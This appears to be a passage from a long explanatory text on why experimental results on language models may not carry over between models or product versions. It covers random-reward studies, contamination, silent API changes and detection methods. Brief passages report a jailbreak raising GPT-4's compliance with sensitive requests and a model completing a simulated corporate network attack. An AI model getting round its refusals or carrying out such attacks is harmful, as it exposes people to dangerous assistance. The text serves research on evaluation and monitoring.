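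Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. Random rewards noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They did little for Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually harmed it. They produced only marginal gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a post-trained version of the first model. The effect therefore varied between model families and between two versions within one family.

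Some of the apparent gain came from how researchers measured the starting point. Alibaba's official chat template, the fixed wording that surrounds a question, made the original Qwen model much less accurate. Wu and colleagues found that much of the model's gain during reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it already had without the template. They still judged that random rewards helped this model, and they tried to explain why Llama had not responded the same way.

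Both models have public weights, but Alibaba has not released the Qwen2.5 corpus. Outsiders who suspected that the corpus had a particular property had to look for evidence of it in the model's behaviour.

### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data was contaminated with test problems. The data came from the web, where test problems often appear with their solutions, so random rewards might have helped the model retrieve memorised answers. To check, they gave models the opening part of each problem and had them complete it, always choosing the most probable next token. A model that was not trained on a problem should rarely reproduce the rest of it word for word.

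Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, and Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8 percent. Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of these partial problems correctly, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. Given only the first 40 percent, Qwen completed 39.2 percent of the problems exactly and Llama 0.6 percent. On a newly released version of another test, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problems when given the first 60 percent of each. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen completed 20 percent of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones.

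This is convincing evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show that memory caused the gains from random rewards. Qwen is also better at mathematics than Llama, and perhaps a capable model can benefit from noisy training. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. Random rewards should also help on these new problems if ability explains the gains, but not if memory does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards and surpassed the original model's estimated ceiling. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewards for wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. The researchers concluded that contamination was the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

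The experiment uses the same Qwen model on both tests, which holds constant every undisclosed fact about its training. However, the tests differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 includes problems posed in words, whereas the new test consists of long expressions to evaluate, sometimes to many decimal places. Random rewards might fail on these expressions because the model has no useful behaviour there to reinforce, whether or not it has memorised anything.

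Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for evidence of memorization inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen became better at predicting the answers in MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The team then copied internal signals from the trained Qwen model into the original one and found middle layers that appeared to trigger the retrieval of answers. They could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. This goes further than the completion test because it measures the effect of changing the suspected mechanism.

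Yan and colleagues' evidence still leaves some of the gains unexplained. They classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute those gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

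Another test, MinervaMath, fits the contamination account poorly. Yan and colleagues report that it showed one of the two largest changes under spurious rewards, but in the audit by Wu and colleagues, Qwen completed only 0.37 percent of its problems when given the first 60 percent of each. Qwen may have learned the answers from reworded copies that the audit would miss. Even so, using exact completion to predict where random rewards would help would have given the wrong answer for this test.

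### Clipping, model strength and prompts

Shao's team had offered a different explanation, based on clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can raise the probability of a token. With the common limit of 20 percent, a token at 50 percent can rise to 60 percent, while a token at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. Training may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write, even when the rewards are random, which would help a model whose usual approach works well.

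Chen and colleagues derived a limit on this bias and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but this alone does not improve accuracy. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, later recorded large gains in a group of runs where no update reached the clipping limit. Clipping is therefore not necessary for the gains, though it may affect training stability.

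Chen and colleagues instead emphasise the strength of the model. Random rewards do damage when they favour a wrong answer over a right one. An accurate model writes fewer wrong answers, so fewer of them can be rewarded by chance. They report gains in Qwen-Math, Llama models and QwQ, another model family, and argue that contamination alone can't explain the gains.

This seems to contradict the finding that Llama did not benefit, but the studies may not have tested comparable models. Wu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas Chen and colleagues' experiments included distilled variants. Readers can't tell from the name "Llama" which additional training a version received. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and co-authors, who object that the reported gains came from details of the algorithm and flaws in evaluation, and who found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse.

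Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. If all the prompts are mathematics problems that the model usually solves, random rewards will mostly strengthen good answers. If the prompts cover every sort of conversation, random rewards strengthen arbitrary behaviour and may erode the model's abilities. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. According to Mao and colleagues' summary of the results, the model improved when trained on the mathematics problems, but when trained on the chatbot prompts it improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. The chatbot set was a hundred times larger as well as broader, so breadth may not fully explain the difference.

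What someone must know to apply the result to another model depends on which account is right. Clipping and prompts are part of the experimenter's method, which a paper can report in full. Strength and contamination are properties of the model. Outsiders can estimate strength from test scores, so if strength explained everything, they could predict the effect of random rewards without knowing the corpus. If contamination also matters, they need to know what the corpus contained, which only the developer can look up.

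### Two checkpoints of one model

Mao and colleagues compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, a fully open model with 7 billion weights. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The two had the same architecture and size and shared almost all of their training.

In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own answers, so a better model also trains on better answers. The researchers removed this difference by storing answers from each checkpoint and training both checkpoints on each set. Within a pair of runs, both checkpoints received the same answers, the same coin-toss rewards and the same starting values for the small set of added weights that training adjusts. Each of the four combinations had 16 runs of 500 updates. The researchers tested the models on 200 arithmetic word problems that they had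 generated from templates and kept out of the training.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that learned from them | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Range of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 0.5–9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 1.5–80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 0.0–14.0% |
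| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 10.5–57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. Each pair of learners had the same training material, so the difference must come from the learners themselves.

Results varied widely between runs, especially in the second row, where one run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent while nine of the 16 finished below their starting point. Without that run, the row's mean gain would have been 0.4 points instead of 4.5. The improvement was more general in the last row, where 13 of the 16 runs finished higher than they started.

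Coin-toss rewards should produce some spread between runs. Every pattern of rewards is as likely as its opposite, so for a fixed set of answers, A and the updates computed from it average to zero. An individual run can still drift, in directions that depend partly on the model and the prompts. A study with only one run per model could therefore find a gain, a loss or no change from the same checkpoint.

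Only one of the researchers' six planned statistical tests remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In that test, both checkpoints learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers, and the mid-training checkpoint changed by an average of 13.6 points up or down, compared with 1.8 for the pretraining checkpoint. None of the planned tests of improvement was significant after this correction. In a separate calculation, the checkpoints' mean gains differed by 10.7 points (95 percent interval 3.3 to 19.0) when they learned from the mid-training checkpoint's answers, and by 3.9 points (−5.1 to 14.8) when they learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the starting checkpoint affects how much a model changes than that it affects how much a model improves.

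The results also depend on the scoring rule. The models often answered a question and then invented another, and the main rule could pick up a number from the invented one. Under a second rule, which ignored everything after a new question began, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5 percent and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5 percent. Training then lowered the pretraining checkpoint's average to 28.8 or 21.2 percent, depending on the source of the answers, and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to 38.4 or 39.3 percent. The researchers chose the second rule before training but did not validate it. If it is the better measure, the contrast between the checkpoints is larger than in the main figures, and random rewards harmed the checkpoint that started out stronger.

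That possibility is a reason not to predict the effect from strength alone, although Chen and colleagues' account concerns models that learn from their own answers. A comparison of two earlier OLMo 2 checkpoints, this time with correct rewards, gives another reason. Both scored 3.5 percent before training. After training, four runs from the checkpoint at 462 billion tokens averaged about 5 percent, while four from the checkpoint at 839 billion tokens averaged about 31 percent. Four runs each are too few for a firm estimate, but the case illustrates the earlier warning that models with equal benchmark scores may still differ in the trait that alters an effect.

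Mao and colleagues also tested random rewards in the ordinary setting, where each checkpoint learns from its own answers. Over eight runs, accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points for the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and 26.8 points for one early in mid-training. After another 8 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards lowered accuracy by an average of 11.8 points. Chance probably accounts for some of this swing, since the last two figures were the highest and lowest averages among 12 mid-training checkpoints. Even so, the results don't support a single figure for the effect of random rewards on OLMo 2.

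### What changed when mid-training began

OLMo 2 is fully open, so anyone can look up what changed between the two checkpoints. The mid-training mixture contained material resembling the test problems, including the training portion of GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. The rest of the data mixture also changed, as did the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Any of these changes, or some combination of them, could have altered the response to random rewards. The experiment shows that something in the transition to mid-training mattered, but it doesn't identify which change was responsible.

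Some runs with random rewards improved greatly, which conflicts with the claim that contamination explains everything, at least if contamination means having seen the test questions. Mao and colleagues generated their own problems, so OLMo 2 is unlikely to have memorised them, although template-made problems could by chance match something in a large corpus. Yan and colleagues had also tested OLMo 2 with partial prompts and found no sign of memorised test problems.

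The findings could be reconciled if prior exposure includes learning a method as well as storing answers. Qwen may have improved on MATH-500 because it had stored the answers, while OLMo 2 may have improved on new word problems because mid-training had taught it the method. Mao and colleagues draw this distinction. If so, Wu and colleagues may be right about Qwen on MATH-500, but their explanation may not account for every gain from random rewards.

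It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better mathematics. In the ordinary setting, 15 runs with random rewards finished with at least 50 percent accuracy. When the researchers required the answer on a separate line in the requested format, all 15 fell below 50 percent, and 11 scored zero. The models produced the right number more often but did not follow the instructions. Part of the gain might come from a change in how the models end their answers, which makes the number easier for the scoring program to find.

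Olmo 3, another open model, adds to the uncertainty. Clay and colleagues treat it as a model whose scores do not rise under random rewards. But Mao and colleagues saw the average score of a late mid-training checkpoint rise from 30 to 47.7 percent over eight runs, with half of the runs gaining more than 10 points. The two groups used different tests and checkpoints, so both statements may be accurate.

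### Why one contrast cannot identify a cause

Suppose that the effect of an intervention depends on K hidden properties of a model and that their contributions simply add up. The difference in effect between models A and B is then

τ_A − τ_B = β₁(u₁A − u₁B) + … + β_K(u_KA − u_KB).

Each u is the value of one property, such as the share of mathematics in mid-training. Each β is that property's moderation strength, or how much the effect changes when the property changes by one unit. An experiment on two models gives a single number, the left side of the equation.

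Many combinations of values on the right side will produce that number. For example, if random rewards help one model by 20 points more than another, contamination might contribute all 20 points, or contamination and extra mathematics text might contribute 10 each. Contamination might also contribute 30 while a difference in post-training takes 10 away. These explanations fit the experiment equally well, but they predict different results for a third model that is contaminated and otherwise resembles the second.

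Disclosure alone would not solve this problem. Even if both developers published every u, there would still be one equation with K unknown strengths. To estimate K strengths and a common starting effect, researchers need at least K + 1 models, and the properties must vary separately among them. If models that are good at mathematics always have contaminated corpora, adding more such models won't separate the effect of mathematical ability from that of contamination. Properties can also interact, which adds more unknowns. When results vary as much as OLMo 2's, researchers also need many runs to measure the left side of the equation accurately.

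A controlled experiment compares conditions that differ in only one way. Tice and colleagues came close by pretraining models designed to differ only in their text about AI. They could therefore attribute the fall from 45 to 9 percent to the added documents, apart from side effects such as a change in the order of the training data. Two checkpoints of one model share their architecture, size and most of their corpus, so a difference between their results has few possible causes. Qwen and Llama come from different companies and have very little in common, so a difference between their results shows that some property matters but gives little evidence about which one.

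Wu and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by keeping the same model and changing the test. Yan and colleagues avoided part of it by changing the suspected mechanism inside one model. Both approaches give better evidence about the cause than another comparison of Qwen and Llama would, but both require control over the model's weights.

### Setting the hidden trait directly

In another experiment, Clay and colleagues showed the influence of an effect modifier by setting its value themselves. They wanted to train a model to produce a particular film quotation. They first fine-tuned one copy of the model to produce the quotation more often and another to produce it almost never. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to both copies, rewarding only responses that contained the full quotation.

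The copy that already tended to produce the quotation learned quickly. The other did not learn at all, because it never produced the quotation and so was never rewarded. Unmodified models differed in the same way. Qwen2-7B, which began with a probability of about 3.5 percent, succeeded after a delay of about 40 training steps. Qwen3-1.7B, which began at about 0.5 percent, failed.

Simple probability explains why small differences in the starting rate matter. If a model produces the quotation with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent responses is

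1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 100 responses, this chance is about 97 percent when p is 3.5 percent, about 39 percent when p is 0.5 percent, and about one in ten thousand when p is one in a million. Someone who tested the procedure only on Qwen2-7B would conclude that it works and would be wrong about the smaller model. The fine-tuned copies provide stronger evidence because, unlike those two models, they do not differ in size or generation.

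The modifier matters less if researchers change the reward. Clay and colleagues also gave responses partial credit based on how closely they resembled the quotation. They report that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that a model almost never produced at the start, if the rewards are detailed and correct enough. A developer choosing between two versions of an intervention might therefore prefer the one whose effect depends less on a hidden trait, even if the other works better in the models tested so far.

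The trait in this experiment was simple enough to measure by sampling responses. A disposition to deceive or seek power is harder to measure because it can't be identified by counting a single sentence. Tice and colleagues asked small models to choose between two written actions, which captures only part of such a disposition. The choices indicate a tendency, but they don't show what a model would do in a long task with real tools.

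### From open models to closed ones

All of these experiments used open-weight or fully open models, or models the researchers had trained themselves. None measured a hidden effect modifier in a closed commercial model, where outsiders cannot run the central comparisons.

The experiments therefore show that the kinds of training choices developers withhold can change a result, and sometimes reverse it. They do not measure how often this happens in closed models or how large the changes are there. The models were also small, and commercial developers apply much more post-training than Tice and colleagues did. More post-training might weaken the influence of the pretraining corpus. But Tice and colleagues cite evidence that this influence grows with model size and the amount of data, so large closed models may not be less affected.

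If an intervention works in Qwen and fails in Llama, outsiders cannot tell from these experiments which of the two a closed model will resemble.

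## What if the model changes while its name stays the same?

Outsiders can run some experiments on a closed model itself, such as comparing two ways of wording a question. They don't need to transport the results to another model, but only while the model stays the same. Developers update their products, often without changing the name, so someone who measured an effect in March's version (the source) must transport it to the version on sale in June (the target).

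Two versions of one product are probably more alike than Qwen and Llama, but a result from one version may still not hold for the other. In the OLMo 2 experiments, the average effect of random rewards went from a gain to a loss within 8 billion tokens of further training, although chance may explain part of the change.

### The versioning problem

Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. A researcher who tests a model assumes that its outputs are informative about whatever model later has the same name, but developers of closed models do not guarantee that. OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly, has not always announced the changes, and releases them to some users before others. In March 2026, when Michaelov and colleagues wrote, GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default could change with each release. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two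 researchers may be testing different systems on the same day.

Researchers also cannot assume that a small update has small effects. Michaelov and colleagues cite work in which more pretraining on similar text abruptly changed a model's internal state or its performance. If an update happens in the middle of a study, the researchers report an average over two versions. They can separate the two versions' results only if they know when the update happened.

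### Changes outside the weights

A developer can change a product's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Separating the model's influence from that of the parts around it is difficult, and Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. These parts include system prompts, filters, web search, routing (which decides which of several models answers a request) and decoding (the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities). Developers rarely state the decoding rule, and even interfaces that let users adjust it don't offer fully repeatable output.

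Such changes can alter the effect of the hypothetical safety fine-tune. Suppose again that the fine-tune lowers harmful compliance from 40 to 20 percent in a model with the trait U, and from 8 to 4 percent in a model without it. Throughout the table, both models keep the same weights, and only the surrounding product changes.

| Change to the product (hypothetical) | Compliance without the fine-tune | Compliance with it | Cut |
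|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| A filter blocks three-quarters of harmful answers at random | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| A filter blocks answers to exactly the requests that the fine-tuned model refuses | 20% | 20% | none |
| A router sends half of the requests to the model without U | 24% | 12% | 12 points |

In three of the rows, the fine-tune still halves compliance, so a researcher who used ratios would have predicted those results correctly. Ratios also fail with the selective filter, because it already removes the compliance that the fine-tune would have removed. System prompts and tools can have similar effects. An instruction to answer in one word could remove the benefit of asking a model to reason step by step, and a built-in calculator could make such prompting unnecessary for arithmetic.

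Some of these changes are accidents. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and weeks passed before anyone detected them. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions that year, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. A researcher testing either product at those times would have measured effects in a system that its developer did not intend to run.

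### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known study of changes between versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then ran ChatGPT. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4.

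Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction.

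Testing a model only on primes cannot show whether its ability to tell primes from composites has changed. Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability q. Its accuracy is q on primes and 1 − q on composites, so its accuracy on an equal mixture is 50 percent whatever q is. If q falls from 0.976 to 0.024, accuracy on primes falls by 95 percentage points, although the model could never tell the two kinds of number apart. A real loss of ability could produce the same fall.

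Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do under some prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does under a particular prompt. Developers regularly fine-tune their models, which in this account mainly changes behaviour. The study's programming result fits this distinction. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. The researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

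In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 numbers, half of them composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent, so the March version of GPT-4 could distinguish many of the primes from the composites. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that all four versions were guessing. Their composites may have been harder, since they had left out numbers with factors below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit.

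The revised study also reports a change in an effect, which matters more for transport than the accuracy figures do. In March, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 points. In June, the same instruction raised it by 0.1 points, so recommending it based on the March result would have been useless advice by then.

The effect of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, also changed. In March, GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions when the researchers asked them plainly and 78 when they used the jailbreak. In June, it answered 5 and 31. The jailbreak's effect fell from 57 to 26 percentage points when measured as a difference, but rose from a factor of 3.7 to 6.2 when measured as a ratio. The second ratio is very imprecise because GPT-4 answered only five of the plainly asked questions in June.

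OpenAI had labelled these versions by date, so researchers could compare them, but it had not explained how they differed. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story in the affair, and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

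In 2026, two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview got different results on the same test. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to partners to use in securing their software. Before the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer checkpoint had finished it in 6 of 10.

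Twice as many successes looks like a clear improvement, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. Suppose the two checkpoints are equally capable, and that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeed. In 62,120 of them, one checkpoint gets at least six successes and the other at most three. The two-sided p-value is therefore

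62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37.

If the two checkpoints had the same true success rate, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time, so these counts alone do not establish whether the rates differ. The 95 percent interval for the change in success rate, calculated with Newcombe's method, which suits small samples, runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

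Other evidence favours a real improvement. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives 0 of 10 for every other model. An exact test that combines the two simulations yields a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05. Epoch AI also compared results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests and judged the newer checkpoint much stronger.

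The checkpoint that AISI described in April was not the one that partners received. Other published tests had the same problem. Epoch AI explains that some people compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint, found little difference and doubted Anthropic's claims. They were right about the early checkpoint. Anyone who applies an evaluation of a pre-release checkpoint to the product is transporting the result from one model to another, and training between the two may have changed both the baseline and the effect of any safeguard. AISI notes that later iterations of a model can change estimates of its abilities even without a new release.

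### How outsiders detect a silent change

AISI knew it had received a different checkpoint. Users usually have to find out for themselves, most simply by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. Answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because most systems choose words at random according to the model's probabilities. Servers also process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Investigators therefore collect several answers on each occasion and use a two-sample test to check whether the answers from two occasions could have come from the same distribution.

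*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of answers by counting the substitutions needed to turn one into another. The test indicates a change if answers from different dates need significantly more substitutions than answers from the same date. Another method, which *DiFR* (2025) attributes to Zhu and co-authors, ranks an interface's answer among about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. Investigators need the weights to run that copy, so they can't use this method on a closed model.

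Some interfaces return more than text. Along with each token they give log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and repeat this ten times on each occasion. They then compute

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(1) − āᵢ(2)|,

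where n is the number of different tokens that appeared and āᵢ(1) and āᵢ(2) are the average log probabilities of token i on the two occasions. To find out whether S is larger than chance would make it, they shuffle all 20 replies, split them into two groups of ten and compute S again, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as in the real data.

They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, with changes ranging from a single step of fine-tuning to the removal of all the weights. In the table, AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a comparison in which the model changed than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

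| Method | Data from each occasion | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts, as in *Model Equality Testing* | 10 answers to each of 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 10 answers to each of 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | 10 replies to one prompt | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. An endpoint is an address at which a provider offers a particular model. For the other endpoints, they devised a test that needs only the text a model returns. It uses prompts they call border inputs, for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable.

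Such ties become very sensitive at low temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a system prefers likelier tokens. If the model gives two tokens the scores z₁ and z₂ and the temperature is T, the ratio of their probabilities is

p₁ / p₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂) / T).

When two tokens are exactly tied, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 at every temperature. Suppose a small update raises the first token's logit, z₁, by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the ratio becomes 1.01, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000, and the second token almost never appears in the output.

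To find border inputs, the team sent each of many short prompts three times and kept those whose answers differed. They found at least one on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. They then used up to five such prompts per model, collecting 50 reference answers to each at the start and three new answers at each check. Three answers to one prompt would be too few, since an unchanged model split evenly between two tokens would give the same token all three times with 25 percent probability (2 × (1/2)³). With five prompts, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open-weight models, compared with 0.61 for the best competing method that used only text at a similar cost.

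### Silent changes in commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues also used log probabilities to monitor real services, checking 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of what the providers had done, so they set a high bar for reporting a change. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

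Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Public weights therefore solve the versioning problem only for researchers who run a downloaded copy themselves. Someone who uses the same model through a commercial service depends on the provider not to change it.

The team detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated version of GPT-4o. This is some evidence that OpenAI kept its fixed versions stable, but it is limited because the team watched these endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. If detectable changes occurred at random λ times a year on each endpoint, the chance of seeing none would be exp(−6.9λ), which stays above 5 percent until λ reaches about 0.43. OpenAI could therefore have made a detectable change to each endpoint about every two and a half years, on average, without any appearing in the data. The team did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's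 Azure service.

The later study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days with border inputs and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI, a hosting company, had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. On 29 January it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Anyone who kept using the old name and did not read the changelog was now experimenting on a model with about twice as many weights. These figures do not show how often the leading closed models change, because the team chose endpoints where it had found a border input, and most of the models were cheap.

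### What a detected change leaves unknown

A test of this kind can show that something changed, but not what. New weights, a different system prompt, coarser rounding to save money and a new type of processor can all shift the same log probabilities. In a selection diagram, a detected change justifies adding an S node but doesn't show which variable the node should point to.

An experimental result may still apply after an alarm. The methods can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may leave the effect of a prompt or a safety measure unchanged. The appropriate response is to measure the effect again, which researchers can do if the intervention is a prompt, but not if it is a fine-tune that only the developer could apply.

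A model may have changed even if monitoring detects nothing. The letter "x" would not trigger a new filter for questions about weapons, so the log probabilities could stay the same while compliance with such questions fell to zero. All three methods in the table also had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. A provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them from an unchanged copy, although Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to its reputation would deter it. Researchers who want to know whether a particular effect has survived should therefore also repeat prompts from the original experiment.

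### Dated snapshots and retired models

The most direct remedy for silent changes is a dated snapshot that the developer promises not to update, which lets researchers name the exact model they used and return to it. Michaelov and colleagues want developers to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give assurances about both. They knew of no developer of closed models that did all of this. Until one does, they advise researchers to report the approximate version and the date of each run, so that readers can tell when not to expect the same behaviour.

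Snapshots also expire. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept them for only a few months. The two GPT-3.5 versions in the prime-number study and the original GPT-3 models are no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiments that used them.

Retiring a closed model prevents replication and can also keep researchers from measuring properties of the source that they may learn only years later matter for transport. Suppose someone discovers that the benefit of step-by-step prompting depends on how readily a model follows formatting instructions. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can go back and measure that, but for a retired closed model, outsiders have only the prompts and answers that the original researchers saved, which will help only if they include formatting instructions.

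## How can the missing facts be obtained?

Legally required summaries of training data seldom give the value of an effect modifier. Researchers can instead infer facts about a closed model's training from its behaviour, which needs no permission but gives uncertain answers. Developers can also let outsiders examine their records. This can give exact answers, but the developers usually then control part of what the outsiders may publish.

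In the running example, researchers want to know whether a closed model has trait U, and so whether the safety fine-tune would cut its harmful compliance by 20 percentage points or 4.

### Did the model train on this text?

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it learns from, so an unusually high probability for a text suggests that the text was in the training data. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), Shokri and co-authors introduced the idea using shadow models, which imitate the model under investigation. Investigators train some shadow models with the text and others without it, then check which group the real model resembles.

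The test works poorly on the pretraining data of large language models. The training corpora are enormous and most texts are used only a few times, so each text leaves a weak signal. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports limited success against pretrained models and much better results against fine-tuned ones. Many versions of the test also need the model's probabilities for a text the investigator supplies, and closed interfaces often don't provide them.

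Investigators have therefore turned to testing whole collections of documents. Suppose that documents from the training data score only a tenth of a standard deviation higher, on average, than other documents. If investigators compare the averages of n independent documents from each group, they will rank the two groups correctly with probability

Φ(0.1 × √n / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 53 percent for single documents and 99 percent for collections of 1,000.

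Averaging also magnifies every other difference between the collections. If the suspected documents are older or more repetitive than the comparison documents, the test may separate the two even if the model trained on neither. To rule out this false positive, investigators would need to know how the same model would score the documents had it not trained on them, and only the developer could train that model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*, by Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr.

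Even a perfect membership test might not reveal U. A researcher could run the test on a sample of written refusals to estimate what share of them the corpus contains. But U depends on how much of the corpus consists of refusals, and estimating that requires a sample of the corpus itself.

### Imprints of known texts

Another kind of test looks for evidence that a model has memorised a text. The partial-prompt audit of Qwen did this by having the model complete test problems. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, instead hid single words that are hard to guess from the surrounding text, such as the name of a minor character. They measured the difficulty of a word w by its surprisal,

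I(w) = −log P(w | context),

using a small language model to supply the probability P. If the model under investigation restored at least two such words in a passage, they classed the passage as memorised. This test needs only text in and text out, so it works on closed models.

The table shows how well the test did on fiction when the hidden words were characters' names. The researchers reported precision (the share of flagged passages that counted as memorised) and recall (the share of memorised passages that the test found). The false-alarm rates can be calculated from these two figures because about half of the passages came from books that the models could not have seen.

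| Model | Memorised passages found | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 16% | 82% |
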